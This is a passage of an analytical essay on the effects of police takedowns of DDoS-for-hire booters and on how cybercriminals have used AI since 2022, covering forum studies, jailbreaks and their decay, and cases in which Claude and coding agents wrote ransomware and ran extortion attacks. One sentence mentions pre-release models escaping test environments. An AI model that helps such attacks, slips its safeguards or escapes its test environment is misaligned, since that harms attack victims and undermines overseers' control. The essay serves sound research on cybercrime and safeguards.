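Vu and colleagues then applied a regression like the one earlier researchers had used on the 2018 seizures to four sets of attack counts. Two came from honeypots, the Cambridge network and a separate network called AmpPot. The third came from NETSCOUT, which collects alerts from its customers' networks, and the fourth was reported by the booters themselves. The NETSCOUT row covers only UDP attacks, which include most reflection attacks. The raw figures are rounded readings from before and after the first wave, and the modelled changes allow for trend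 and season.

| Data | Weekly attacks, before and after | Raw change | Coefficient | Modelled change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge honeypots | 45,000 to 25,000 | −44% | −0.499 | −39% (−62 to −3) |
| AmpPot honeypots | 80,000 to 40,000 | −50% | −0.564 | −43% (−63 to −13) |
| NETSCOUT, UDP only | 100,000 to 70,000 | −30% | −0.172 | −16% (−26 to −4) |
| Self-reported counts | 55 million to 45 million | −18% | −0.138 | −13% (−20 to −5) |

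All four modelled falls are statistically significant, but the intervals for the honeypots are so wide that the true effect could be very small or very large. The honeypots show the biggest falls, which makes sense if a drop in booter attacks was the main cause, because honeypots record mainly the reflection attacks that booters favour. NETSCOUT's customers see all kinds of attack, many of them from people who have never used a booter.

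Attacks returned to their earlier level within about six weeks in every dataset, and by February 2023 the Cambridge count had exceeded that level. Vu and colleagues found no significant effect from the second wave in any of the four datasets. The honeypot results are inconclusive, because their intervals run from a fall of 27 percent to a rise of 121 percent in the Cambridge data and from a fall of 58 percent to a rise of 9 percent in AmpPot. The other two datasets each rule out a fall of more than about 10 percent.

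### Christmas without a takedown

The first wave came eleven days before Christmas. The table compares its modelled effect with that of Christmas 2021, when attacks fell in some of the data even though there was no takedown. The table also includes NETSCOUT's counts of TCP attacks. Booters also sell these attacks, but the counts include a great deal of other activity.

| Data | Takedown, winter 2022–23 | No takedown, Christmas 2021 |
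|---|---|---|
| Cambridge honeypots | −39% | −37% |
| AmpPot honeypots | −43% | +24% (not significant) |
| NETSCOUT, UDP | −16% | −18% |
| NETSCOUT, TCP | −1% (not significant) | −20% |
| Self-reported counts | −13% | −9% (not significant) |

A crude way to correct for Christmas is to assume that it brings the same change every year as in 2021 and subtract that change. The remainder, attributed to the takedown, is a fall of 4 percent in both the Cambridge data and the booters' own counts, a rise of 2 percent in NETSCOUT's UDP alerts, and a fall of 54 percent in AmpPot. The first three estimates are too imprecise to rule out a real fall of 10 percent or more, but alone they give no reason to believe there was one.

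The TCP row is evidence against a holiday explanation for the 2022 drop. In 2021, UDP and TCP attacks both fell by about a fifth, as one would expect if gamers and attackers were away from their computers. In 2022, only UDP attacks, the type most associated with booters, fell beyond what trend and season predicted, and a holiday would not affect them alone. This argument depends on the regression model, though, because the raw TCP count also fell by a fifth that winter, from about 300,000 a week to 240,000, and the model attributes nearly all of that to the season.

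The timing of the drop in attacks is probably the best evidence that the takedown had an effect. *Global DDoS-for-hire Takedown*, by Kristoff, compared the winters of 2021 and 2022 and found a gradual decline in the first and a sudden drop in the second that coincided almost exactly with the seizures. Reflection attacks that used time servers averaged 40 percent fewer after 15 December than in the equivalent period before it. Attacks on a large American broadband provider and a large European hosting company also dropped suddenly and stayed low until the end of January. Kristoff had found NETSCOUT's totals too broad to support a conclusion before he turned to particular networks and methods, so some of the close match in timing comes from his choice of where to look. But networks with many gamers and methods that booters sell were the obvious places to look. He called the decrease in global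 attacks "probable".

The seizures very likely reduced attacks, but by less than the raw figures suggest. Vu and colleagues treat their estimates as an upper bound on the combined effect of the police action and the holiday.

### The 55 million attacks a week

The figure of 55 million attacks a week in the last row of the first table can't be right. It is more than 1,200 times the Cambridge honeypots' count and nearly 140 times the number of UDP and TCP attacks that NETSCOUT's customers reported. Honeypots miss many booter attacks, but not on that scale.

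The 55 million figure can be checked against Clayton and Kristoff's talk, which listed the 15 busiest booters in the week before the seizures and the average number of attacks a day that each one claimed. Together they claimed about 80,000 a day, or 0.56 million a week, which is about a hundredth of 55 million. Smaller booters would add to this, but not nearly enough to close the gap. The National Crime Agency's *NCA infiltrates cyber crime market with disguised DDoS sites* (2023) credits one of the seized booters with over 30 million attacks in its whole existence, a notably large total.

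A misplaced factor of 100 in the published series would explain this without affecting the percentage changes. The other possibility, which would matter more, is that a few booters published absurd totals that Clayton and Kristoff left off their list. According to Vu and colleagues, two booters accounted for over half of all self-reported attacks, survived both waves and stayed about the same size. If so, the whole drop of 10 million came from the remaining booters, which must have lost at least 36 percent of their attacks, and the 13 percent in the table badly understates how much a typical booter lost.

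The talk partly supports this second reading. The 14 busiest booters in the week before 26 December claimed about 52,000 attacks a day, a third fewer than the top 14 claimed before the seizures, and Clayton and Kristoff wrote that most booters' activity was down by half. But the busiest booter on their earlier list lost its domain and returned at 56 percent of its former size, so it is hard to say which two booters "survived", unless that includes coming back under a new name.

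Even 0.56 million a week is 12 times what the Cambridge honeypots recorded. That gap is believable because honeypots miss some attacks and booters probably count every order, whether or not it worked.

### Fewer visits, as many attacks

By February 2023, attacks had returned to normal, but visits to the revived booters were still a fraction of what they had been. It is unclear who was ordering the attacks if people had stopped going to the sites.

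The visit and attack figures differ partly because the visit counts cover only some of the sites. Vu and colleagues collected Similarweb estimates for the seized domains, their replacements and the police decoys, but not for the booters that the police never touched, which were about half of the market, or for new ones that opened afterwards. In a Light Blue Touchpaper post, the same team wrote that the recovery came from a scattering of smaller services. None of the newcomers gained a significant share, whereas in 2018 one surviving booter ended up with most of the market. Customers who moved to these smaller services would no longer appear in the visit figures, but their attacks would still be counted.

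Visitors are also a poor proxy for attackers, since most of the accounts in the leaked databases never launched an attack. A seizure should scare off or lose the curious first, while the regulars soon learn the new address. The figures from the talk fit this. Ten revived booters on the late December list claimed a combined 45,000 or so attacks a day, 57 percent of their normal 78,000 or so, while revived sites as a whole had about a quarter of their old traffic. These ten were the most successful returns, so the comparison overstates how well revived booters did in general, but a booter that loses three-quarters of its visitors and two-fifths of its attacks has mostly lost people who weren't attacking much. The same thing happened to vDOS after it lost PayPal.

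Orders sent automatically or through a chat channel don't involve a visit to the site. In the first days after the December seizures, the addresses taken down were still receiving about 1,400 batches of automated orders a day. Starting the following March, one account spent about six weeks repeatedly ordering three-hour attacks on the same few victims from a seized booter, apparently without anyone noticing that no attacks were happening. Vu and colleagues suspect the account belonged to a reseller.

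If part of the December dip was due to Christmas, part of the recovery was due to the holidays ending, which leaves less to explain. Vu and colleagues lean towards new booters and persistent demand as the explanation for the recovery. Visit counts for the untouched and newly opened booters would show how much of the traffic moved and how much disappeared, but no one seems to have published them. I suspect the half of the market missing from the visit data accounts for most of the puzzle. The collapse in visits is not evidence that four-fifths of the demand went away.

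### Booters run by the police

Around the time of the first wave, the NCA put up several booters of its own. They looked real and were meant to attract customers whose usual site had disappeared. Anyone who registered got a warning instead of an attack, and the NCA kept the details they had entered. It said that police would contact British users and that it was passing information about the others to forces abroad. Officers made a limited number of home visits.

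The NCA revealed the scheme on 24 March 2023 by replacing one of the sites with a notice that it had been a police operation. It refused to say how many others there were or how long they had been running. Alan Merrett of its cyber crime unit said customers "can't be sure who is actually behind them, so why take the risk?"

Police have secretly run criminal markets before. In 2017 Dutch officers were already operating Hansa, an online drug market, when the closure of its rival AlphaBay brought in many new users, and the FBI ran a fraud forum called DarkMarket a decade earlier. Those operations collected evidence and had to stay secret until they ended. The NCA collected data too, but according to Vu and colleagues its main aim was to weaken trust in the market, which only works if the public finds out. Booter customers pay a stranger in advance and have nowhere to complain, so they depend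 on the site being what it appears to be. One exposed decoy makes customers a little more suspicious of every other booter, including the ones that work, and the NCA doesn't have to build many as long as nobody knows how many decoys there are.

The decoys attracted an estimated 7,001 visits in the two months around the first wave. The busiest day was 30 December 2022, with 1,234 visits, about a third of the traffic to the seized and revived booters that day. Each decoy drew about four times as many visits as the average seized or revived site. After roughly a week, visits had mostly stopped. The total is tiny compared with the 20,000 or more visits a day that the real booters had been getting, but the campaign was aimed at Britain. British visitors made up under 5 percent of the traffic to the seized sites, or roughly 1,000 visits a day before the takedown, so the decoys received about a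 week's worth of British traffic, assuming their visitors were British.

Nobody has published how many of these visitors registered, how many got a warning, or what they did next. The researchers could track some movements between sites once the decoys also showed police notices. Visitors went directly from a seized booter to a retired decoy 7,289 times, and from a retired decoy to a seized booter 6,849 times. So people who saw one police notice often tried another address, at least in the short term.

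The change in attitudes is easier to see but harder to attribute. Five years earlier, people on HackForums had mostly joked about how little the British police could do. After the first wave, posts showed more fear of arrest, and claims that booting is legal or that nobody cares about it were much rarer. Some users warned each other about fake booters, and one added that the operators would go on making money as they always had. These posts are few, and by 2023 the forum had drifted towards fraud and get-rich-quick schemes, so it may no longer be good evidence about people who buy attacks.

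### Was it entrapment?

Entrapment usually means that the police induce someone to commit a crime they would otherwise have been unlikely to commit. Vu and colleagues ask whether police-run markets in general involve entrapment and whether they could cause harm of their own, but don't try to answer. Readers of Krebs on Security (2023) argued about entrapment at length when the news came out. Defenders of the decoys pointed out that visitors had gone looking for a booter, picked the decoy from a list and signed up, and that the NCA was promising warnings rather than prosecutions. One noted that English law has no defence of entrapment. That is true, but a judge can stop a prosecution if the state has in effect created the crime.

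Defenders of the decoys have the stronger argument on entrapment, if the sites worked as the NCA described. The sites carried out no attacks, so nobody could commit one through them, and a person who only receives a letter has no trial in which to plead entrapment. The case would be different if the police had advertised heavily to people with no interest in booters, delivered attacks to keep up the pretence, or saved the registrations for later charges. Advertising a decoy is also difficult, because search engines may be reluctant to run adverts for a fake criminal service, even from the police.

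The other objections are about side effects. A journalist or researcher who signs up to see how booters work goes into the same file as everyone else, and the NCA's announcement didn't say how long it keeps the data. Another reader predicted that customers would learn to use a throwaway email address and hide their location next time. That is a real risk, because every publicised warning gives customers a reason to hide their location. Few do so now, which makes letters and visits possible.

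### Operation PowerOFF since 2023

Police operations continued through 2024, without another four-year gap. German officers closed a booter and arrested its operators in April, and in November they seized a popular DDoS review site and arrested two people. In December, again just before Christmas, police took down 27 booters, arrested three operators and identified 300 users for further action. Between April and August 2024, the NCA also sent Google at least 25 requests to remove booters from its results. Vu and colleagues found that booters had almost disappeared from search engines, and the first few pages of results were now mostly news, takedowns and legal warnings. This loss of visibility may have a more lasting effect than the seizures and arrests, given how much closing a single forum section seems to have done in 2016, but no one has yet measured its effect on attacks.

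*DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform* (Greig, 2026) reports that Polish police arrested four people in 2025 and accused them of running six booters, with prices from €10. Akamai reports that when the authorities acted against Aisuru and other large botnets in March 2026, they also shut down the DDoS-for-hire services that sold access to those botnets.

The largest operation so far became public on 13 April 2026. *Operation PowerOFF* (Paganini, 2026) reports that police in 21 countries carried out 25 searches, arrested four people and seized 53 domain names. They also sent warning emails and letters to more than 75,000 users, 250 times as many as they had singled out in December 2024. The names came from seized databases that together held more than three million accounts, so the police contacted about one account in forty. Judging by the databases leaked ten years earlier, many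 of the others were probably duplicates, accounts with dead email addresses or accounts of people who had looked around but never paid.

The Brussels Times' *Europol-backed crackdown on DDoS-for-hire users targets 75,000 in global bust* (2026) reports that Europol, the European Union's police agency, says the operation is now in a "prevention phase". This includes search adverts aimed at young people, the removal of more than 100 web addresses from search results, and warnings posted on the blockchains (the public payment records of cryptocurrencies) that booters' customers use. The blockchain warnings are new, and they go to people who have already paid. The police are moving from the sellers towards the buyers, and from a few dozen suspects to tens of thousands. Nobody has published an evaluation of the 75,000 warnings, though a police force could easily have sent them in randomly chosen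 batches and compared who returned to booters.

### NightmareStresser

On 15 September 2026 the FBI and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police seized the domains of NightmareStresser. The Justice Department called it one of the longest-running booters in the world in a statement carried by Alaska Native News (*FBI Seizes DDoS-for-Hire Domains as Part of Continuing District of Alaska Crackdown*, 2026). The department would not say whether anyone had been arrested. Greig cites security researchers who said the service had over 550,000 users and charged €25 to €19,999. The top price is about a thousand times that of an ordinary subscription, so some customers were presumably resellers or people with more at stake than an online game.

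Accounts of how many attacks NightmareStresser carried out differ by a factor of a thousand. Greig cites court documents that attribute "hundreds" of attacks to it since 2022. *FBI takes down one of the longest-running DDoS-for-hire services* (Markovic, 2026) gives hundreds of thousands, and *FBI Seizes NightmareStresser DDoS-for-Hire Domains in Operation PowerOFF* (Waqas, 2026) gives the same figure but includes attempted attacks. The larger number must be nearer the truth. NightmareStresser was the fifth-busiest booter on Clayton and Kristoff's list, with about 5,000 attacks a day. If it had kept up even the 1,766 a day it claimed just after the first wave of seizures, it would have passed two million by the time the FBI came back.

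NightmareStresser's history is a fair example of how a domain seizure affects a determined operator. The FBI took one of its domains in December 2022. The service was back within two weeks with about a third of its former attacks, and it stayed in business for almost four more years. According to Greig, the Justice Department has charged 12 people over booters in the past eight years and seized more than 100 domains.

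### Booter attacks in 2026

The number of attacks booters launch today is unknown. The attack data that Vu and colleagues analysed end in June 2023, and no later study appears to have separated booter attacks from other DDoS attacks. Across all DDoS attacks, NETSCOUT counted 8,062,971 in the first half of 2025 (*Digital Aftershocks*, 2025) and 8,088,463 in the second half (*Unmasking the Swarm*, 2026). That is about 16 million in a year, compared with the company's rate of 13 million a year in early 2023, as reported by Clayton and Kristoff. The total has therefore grown by perhaps a quarter across three years of seizures, but it includes attacks by botnet owners, political groups and others as well as booter customers, and some of the growth may come from NETSCOUT gaining customers.

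NETSCOUT's *How Botnet-Driven DDoS Attacks Evolved in 2H 2025* says that DDoS-for-hire services became more accessible to nontechnical people in late 2025. NETSCOUT sells protection against such attacks, and its judgement seems to conflict with the near-disappearance of booters from search results, although a service can become easier to use while becoming harder to find.

By their own count, police seized 49 domains in December 2022 and 53 in April 2026. The totals are a rough guide to supply, but they suggest that after more than three years of pressure there were still at least as many domains worth seizing.

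## How people on cybercrime forums have used AI since 2022

ChatGPT, which could write code and explain hacking techniques, became available to anyone with a browser on 30 November 2022. Two weeks later, police carried out the first wave of Operation PowerOFF seizures, which made one kind of attack harder to buy. If AI lowers the skill barrier the way booters did, some early signs should appear on the forums where novices ask for help and shop for tools.

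Hughes and colleagues looked for those signs and concluded that AI had done little for novices by the end of 2025. They also concluded that when coding with AI became common in 2026, it worked mainly for people who already had the skills. Two of the researchers, Collier and Thomas, had earlier measured how police action affected booters.

### What the researchers read

The posts come from CrimeBB, a Cambridge archive of cybercrime forums and chat channels. The researchers searched it for words such as "GPT", "Claude", "prompt" and "AI", kept the whole thread around each match, and discarded threads started before November 2022. This left 97,895 threads up to 10 December 2025.

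Most of those threads are unrelated to using AI for crime, since a word like "model" turns up in all sorts of conversations. The researchers first ran a topic model, a program that groups texts with similar content. They judged 11 of its 122 topics to be about AI, and these never included more than 100 threads a month. That count is too low because the program left 44 percent of the threads on six AI-themed boards ungrouped.

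The researchers read 3,203 threads themselves. They drew 300 at random across forums and dates, and another 300 across topics. An open-weight model that they ran locally had flagged the other 2,603 as discussions of coding or hacking with AI. About a fifth of the flagged threads were irrelevant, which leaves roughly 2,100 relevant discussions in three years. One researcher also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

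The model had labelled 106 of the flagged threads as accounts of AI helping someone past a barrier. This count would have been the most useful in the study, but the model got nearly all of its finer labels wrong, so the researchers discarded them. They therefore based their conclusions about novices on reading the threads rather than on counts.

### Two scenarios

Hughes and colleagues compared the threads with two scenarios that mark the largest and smallest changes they thought plausible.

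Hughes and colleagues called the largest change they considered the Stand-Alone Complex, after the *Ghost in the Shell* anime. In this scenario, AI agents take over most of a criminal gang's work, and sellers package them so that one person can run the whole operation for a steady income. Customers can already use booters to launch attacks they don't understand, but operators would no longer need technical knowledge either, so the market would stop depending on a few skilled server managers. Hughes and colleagues expect that booter and botnet operators would immediately start fighting over infected machines, reflectors, hosting and customers, much as Mirai's operators fought over devices.

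Vibercrime, the scenario with the smallest change, is named after "vibe coding", in which someone describes a program in ordinary language and lets AI write it, paying little attention to the code. In this scenario, criminals adopt AI piecemeal without changing their business models. Skilled coders get more done, though they spend some of the saved time checking the AI's work. Less skilled people may also enter the market and sell a glut of flimsy products, built on code that is full of security holes and that they don't understand.

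### Criminal chatbots

Forum sellers offered novices chatbots with the safeguards supposedly removed and extra training on hacking material. Until late 2024, developers advertised new ones on most of the major forums. The replies were mostly requests for free access, speculation about the future of hacking, and excited posts from people who had got a chatbot to discuss something forbidden. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that novices had learned to hack from these chatbots or built working tools with them.

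The people behind one much-publicised product withdrew it and complained about the press coverage. They wrote that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT" and ran on a small open-weight model that anyone could download.

Experienced criminals were no more impressed. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) examines 163 threads from January to July 2025 on 21 forums, including some that admit members only by invitation or after vetting. The threads mentioned 27 criminal AI products, 21 of them only once or twice. Forum regulars dismissed several as scams or as services that passed questions to an ordinary chatbot. Hughes and colleagues cite an earlier study of 212 such services that ran on just eight underlying systems, a structure much like that of the booter market.

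The prices of criminal chatbots are also hard to justify. Conrad's *DDoS-for-Hire and the Evolving Use of AI* lists one at $50 a month, another at $50 a week, a third at $300 a month and a fourth that is free. A booter subscription costs $10 to $20 a month. Someone who wants to knock a rival offline would pay more for advice from any of the three paid chatbots than for a booter that carries out the attack.

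In December 2026 Antipov reported that sellers were still passing off ordinary AI models to novices as hacking software, typically for a subscription of $20 to $50. According to the security company ReliaQuest, offensive AI tools are expensive to build and still unreliable, so sellers mostly offer access to other people's models rather than new tools. Buyers can often do without a seller because forum users share scripts for building cheap substitutes, as Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*.

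Muncaster (2026), in *Infosecurity Europe*, reports that Cynthia Kaiser of the security company Halcyon described a surge of AI crime tools on the dark web. That may well be true, but a seller can create a new product by renaming someone else's model, so the number of products is better evidence of what sellers think novices will pay for than of what novices can do.

### Who gained up to 2025

Most people who reported real benefits from AI already knew how to code. They used mainstream chatbots to check errors and write routine pieces of a program, where they would once have searched the web or copied from a cheat sheet. Many of the success stories were about day jobs and hobbies. One user got a working script for sorting email from ChatGPT on the first attempt, after trying ten ready-made ones that didn't do quite what he wanted.

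Novices had trouble using AI to write code because they couldn't tell when the code was wrong or what to ask for next. One user posted a method for disguising known malware with AI, and an experienced member replied that if this was the next generation of malware, security analysts could finish their day's work in an hour. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of AI discovering a new vulnerability or making malware meaningfully better. A malware developer in Dupont and colleagues' sample thought AI had "lowered the barrier a little bit" for scripts and scam emails, but that good malware still took advanced knowledge.

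AI caught on much faster in businesses that mass-produce text and pictures. Forum members used it to fill spam blogs, write e-books, keep up conversations in romance scams and run large numbers of fake social media accounts. These businesses make very little from each item, so cheap production helps, although users still reported a lot of manual work. AI also brought new competition, as some romance scammers complained that their potential victims were talking to chatbots instead.

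### Services had already taken most of the gain

Hughes and colleagues' main explanation is that there was little skill left for AI to replace. By 2022 novices could buy or download scripts, stolen website templates and ready-made attacks, and few had any reason to write code. In the University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals, study finds*, Collier and others describe most cybercrime as already industrialised and deskilled.

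If that is right, novices should gain more from AI when they lose their usual booter, and police have made booters much harder to find since December 2022. Yet Hughes and colleagues saw almost no discussion of using AI to scale up DDoS attacks. Customers who stayed in the market apparently looked for another booter.

The explanation doesn't fit everything in the study, though. Romance scammers and spammers also had plenty of ready-made material, including photo packs and scripted conversations, yet AI spread most in these areas. One likely reason is that platforms recognise a scam email or fake profile more easily each time someone reuses it, so a tool that can produce endless variations is useful. Hughes and colleagues found good evidence that forum members used AI in this way, to hide the patterns that give automated accounts away. Junk traffic sent to a home connection, by contrast, works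 just as well the hundredth time. So the ready-made services may have blocked AI only where reuse doesn't make their products less effective.

Hughes and colleagues also think that people overrate chatbots as hacking teachers because they overlook why newcomers join forums. Many join for company and to feel they belong to a hacker scene, and a chatbot that answers their technical questions can't make them part of one.

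### What changed in 2026

The researchers later extended their sample to 10 July 2026, bringing it to 175,290 threads. It grew by about 77,000 threads in seven months, at roughly four times the earlier daily rate. Discussion of AI probably increased sharply, but some of the growth could also come from changes in which forums the archive covered, or from people mentioning AI more routinely in threads about other topics.

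The biggest change was that forum members adopted Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in large numbers for coding, at the same time as the software industry did. They mostly used it to write the ordinary software that an illegal business needs, and seldom to write attack code. The researchers take the many complaints from beginners as further evidence that AI still needed substantial expertise to produce anything useful. Complaints about "technical debt", the later problems caused by hastily written code, also became much more common.

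Many members announced that they had finished a program with AI, then found that nobody would pay for it. AI had helped them write the software, but finding customers was no easier. A booter owner had made a similar point to Collier years earlier, saying that the website was the easy part. Freelance coders reported falling prices and less work, and some people described topping up their income from fraud with low-paid manual jobs. *Cybercriminals Are Worried About AI Taking Their Jobs Too* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the security company Sophos found similar fears on underground forums that June.

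Users began buying and selling "skills" (packaged instructions for AI agents) and services that remove the watermarks AI companies put on images. Scammers sold access to Claude that they didn't have. Members also discussed using agents, mostly for dull maintenance tasks and running bots, and talked much more about phone farms, collections of real handsets that make fake accounts look genuine.

The evidence for 2026 is thinner than for earlier years. The researchers combined 548 threads that their AI classifier had flagged with 100 from a keyword search and 100 from a stratified sample, which left 575 to read after removing duplicates. At most 27 of these came from outside the flagged set, compared with 600 of the 3,203 in the first round. The researchers had warned that flagged threads alone give a "wholly misleading" picture, because the classifier picks out long, detailed posts about coding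 and misses the more common uses of AI.

This skew makes it harder to say how widespread AI coding had become, although the researchers' separate count of threads mentioning Claude also rose rapidly in early 2026. The skew affects the finding about novices less. Beginners who had succeeded with AI coding would be most likely to appear in a sample rich in detailed posts about it, and the researchers still found mostly complaints. Complaints may be overrepresented, however, because people often post nothing when a program works.

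### What the forums reveal about safeguards

At first, forum members could fairly easily find jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. After late 2024 they grew frustrated, because working methods were hard to find and usually lasted a few days or a week before the AI company blocked them. By 2026 the methods were much more elaborate. Hughes and colleagues, who are critical of the AI companies, call this compelling evidence that safeguards really do slow novices down.

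Many users turned to open-weight models, whose safeguards don't change, so a jailbreak that works once keeps working. But these models were weaker and slower, and needed expensive hardware. In Dupont and colleagues' sample, one user begged the others to stop recommending them, saying a hobbyist's gaming computer would never deliver even 1 percent of what commercial models could.

Fear of monitoring also put people off. Experienced members assumed that OpenAI and Anthropic cooperated with the police, and one advised the others to treat every new chat as if they were sitting in an investigator's office. They also suspected that criminal chatbots might be traps or might take whatever their users had stolen. By contrast, researchers found that few booter customers hid their location, so this caution may be more typical of experienced members of vetted forums than of novices.

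Prices are another way to measure safeguards. In 2023 a forum user was selling fake nude images of real women for $1 each, or $75 for 90. Hughes and colleagues point out that such a market can exist only if most buyers can't easily make the images themselves, so a rising price would suggest that safeguards were working. They contrast this market with early 2026, when Grok, the chatbot built into X, let untrained users make sexualised images of real people, and the outcry included calls to ban X. This is the closest parallel to booters in their paper, since the capability had been on sale for years but the scandal came when a mainstream product made it trivial to use.

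Safeguards seem to do little to stop skilled users. A request to write a finished attack is easy to recognise and refuse, but a competent coder can split a project into generic steps that any programmer might ask about. AI was most useful to forum members for routine coding, which often needed no jailbreak.

### How far forum talk can be trusted

Forum posts are only indirect evidence of attacks, and the people with the most to hide have the least reason to post. CrimeBB covers forums that anyone can join. Dupont and colleagues partly fill that gap, since their sample includes vetted communities and they rated about a third of the threads as showing high technical expertise. They reached similar conclusions, even though one of them works for Flare, a security company that might have gained from more alarming findings. But their data end in July 2025, and they warn that experts may keep their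 best methods private and that some posters are undercover analysts.

Hughes and colleagues argue that if AI were giving criminals real new abilities, somebody would be selling guides, prompts or services based on it, because forum members have always turned useful techniques into products. They looked for such a market in running booters, managing botnets and cashing out stolen money, and found none by the end of 2025.

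The lack of a market for a tool can suggest that the tool isn't useful, but this inference is weaker for AI than for earlier tools. A botnet is hard to build, so people pay for a share of someone else's. Claude and ChatGPT are already polished products that anyone can subscribe to. Hughes and colleagues report that when forum users asked for certain AI-driven bots, others told them to use the mainstream companies' own agents, and no market developed on the forums. The absence of a market might mean that AI was useless for those jobs, or that the official version was good enough. Beginners who got all the help they needed from a chatbot might also never have joined a forum.

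The researchers' own views may also have influenced how they read the threads. They describe scenarios in which AI breaks out and takes over infrastructure as apparently science fiction, while noting in the same sentence that a few pre-release models have escaped their test environments. They cite a study in which experienced developers worked 19 percent slower with AI, but that was in early 2025 with much weaker models. Their main advice to industry and police is "don't panic". This doesn't make their reading wrong, and they did report that safeguards worked, which they acknowledged might seem an odd result for such a critical paper. But another team might have described the same 2026 threads as the start of a larger change. The sample also stops in July 2026, and stronger models have come out since.

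The best check on what attackers say about AI would be a record of how they use it. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, analysed logs that Cisco's Talos research group had collected from attackers' machines. The logs contained the attackers' instructions to tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Some attackers are therefore using mainstream coding tools, which fits the forum finding that these mattered more than criminal chatbots. The logs cover only attackers whose machines Talos could observe, so they can't be used to estimate what share of all attackers use AI.

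Researchers outside the security industry see faster change, but mostly in other crimes. In Lancaster University's *UK law enforcement inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime*, a team from Lancaster and the Alan Turing Institute says that criminal use of AI is still at an early stage but accelerating substantially, particularly in financial crime and child sexual abuse material. Hughes and colleagues likewise saw AI making a difference in fraud and fake images.

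The sharpest contrast comes from Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier*, published in July 2026, the month the forum sample ends. Researchers told Axios that the barriers to AI-assisted crime had begun to fall because open-weight models were catching up with commercial ones, underground markets were selling jailbroken models and AI hacking services, and hackers had become comfortable adding AI to their existing work. Most of those quoted work for security companies. The researchers also said that many attacks contained basic mistakes, and that hackers still preferred Claude and ChatGPT because open-weight models took too much expertise and computing power.

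Much of this agrees with the forum study, since people who add AI to existing work already have some skill. The disagreement is about novices. An analyst at the security company Sysdig said that someone with no ransomware skills "could potentially" repeat one largely automated attack. That is a claim about what is possible, whereas Hughes and colleagues describe what forum members were managing to do. A case like this can show that AI has made something possible well before many forum members do it.

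### Do booters now offer AI?

Conrad, writing for NETSCOUT, calls AI an "operational reality" in DDoS-for-hire. Conrad's evidence consists of adverts for criminal chatbots, a 219 percent rise in mentions of malicious AI on the dark web, and a forum post from January 2025 offering a free program that searches for devices with a known flaw. The program's author recommended it for building botnets and said that ChatGPT had helped to improve it. This is an example of AI helping someone to recruit devices, but no booter on Conrad's list offers its customers an AI feature.

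Conrad also treats rising attack numbers as a sign that lower barriers have brought in more attackers, but concedes that no single figure can be attributed to AI alone. NETSCOUT's own totals give this little support, rising only 0.3 percent between the first and second halves of 2025. Woollacott attributes the growing intensity of attacks to very large botnets and hijacked cloud servers, neither of which requires more attackers. Conrad's claim that AI helps operators rebuild seized sites quickly is plausible, but half of the booters that returned after the December 2022 seizures did so within 19 hours, only two weeks after ChatGPT's release.

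Other accounts are forecasts. In IT Pro's *Think DDoS attacks are bad now?*, researchers say that adding conversational AI to these services would "eliminate remaining barriers entirely". TechRadar's *5 ways AI is supercharging DDoS attacks* describes a customer telling a booter's chatbot which platform to take offline and when, but calls this a "theoretical example". The AI mentioned in an advert can also be the target. Mascellino (2026) reports on a Windows botnet whose sellers list "AI API draining" among its features, which probably means running up the bills of victims who pay for AI by use.

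A chatbot would save booter customers very little work, since they only fill in a short form. It could be more useful against well-protected targets, where the attacker has to choose a method and change it when the defence responds. That would make existing customers more dangerous without necessarily adding many new ones. Operators have more to gain because much of their work is tedious upkeep, and AI agents were already doing similar chores for other forum members in 2026.

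Researchers could find out what booters' advertised AI features do simply by buying them. Kopp and colleagues tested a premium plan this way in 2019, but nobody seems to have done the same with an AI feature.

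## Novices who attacked with AI: criminal cases and controlled trials

Police and technology companies have described individual offenders who used AI, and researchers have set people hacking tasks with and without it. This evidence is more direct than forum posts, but its value for judging novices is limited because many of the offenders already had some skill and only one large randomised trial appears to have tested novices on hacking.

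### A ransomware seller who depended on Claude

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes the clearest case of an unskilled offender. Someone in Britain used Claude to write ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files so the attacker can demand payment, and had been selling it on dark web forums since at least January 2025. The basic program cost $400, a kit with a control panel cost $800, and a tool for hiding malware from security software cost $1,200. According to Anthropic, the seller apparently couldn't have written the encryption or fixed complicated faults without Claude.

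The seller still had to decide what the product needed, guide Claude through several stages of development and find buyers. Many forum members with AI-built software got stuck at the last step. Anthropic judged the ransomware capable but reported no victims or sales figures, so the harm is unknown.

The owner of a small booter relies on a skilled supplier, but the ransomware seller relied on AI. Relying on AI is one part of Hughes and colleagues' Stand-Alone Complex scenario. The seller's customers would still have had to get the ransomware onto somebody's computer, which booter customers never have to do.

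The most harmful case in the same Anthropic report is weaker evidence about novices, because the extortionist gave the AI a file of preferred attack methods, which suggests more than a beginner's knowledge. The extortionist used Claude Code, a coding agent that runs commands itself, against at least 17 organisations in about a month, including healthcare providers and emergency services. The agent looked for ways in, collected passwords, chose which data to steal and wrote ransom notes demanding $75,000 to $500,000.

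### Six hundred firewalls

Amazon Web Services' *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking individual or small group who got into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. They had left their plans, code and victims' data on a public server, so the company's researchers could see what the attackers were and weren't able to do.

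The attackers already knew how to run standard hacking tools and automate routine jobs. At least two commercial AI services supplied much of what else they needed, including scripts in several programming languages and step-by-step attack plans. The attackers once gave an AI the full layout of a victim's network and asked how to get further into it.

The attackers got into the firewalls by trying common passwords on internet-facing login pages that had no second login step, without using any software flaws. Mirai did much the same to cameras and routers in 2016 without AI. AI probably mattered more once the attackers were inside. They copied complete password databases from several organisations and targeted backup servers, as criminals often do before deploying ransomware, though AWS reported no ransomware.

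The attackers mostly failed against all but the easiest targets. The AI's instructions were technically accurate, but when a victim had patched a server or blocked a route in, the attackers couldn't fix the attack or devise another, so they moved on to another target. AWS attributes their success to efficiency and scale rather than skill.

By July 2026 an agent could do some of that repair work. In the largely automated ransomware attack that Axios reported, the agent rewrote its attack code in 31 seconds and carried on. The attack contained errors that an experienced extortionist would probably have caught. An analyst told Axios that the AI may have made up the bitcoin address for the ransom, and that the victim's encrypted data could not have been recovered.

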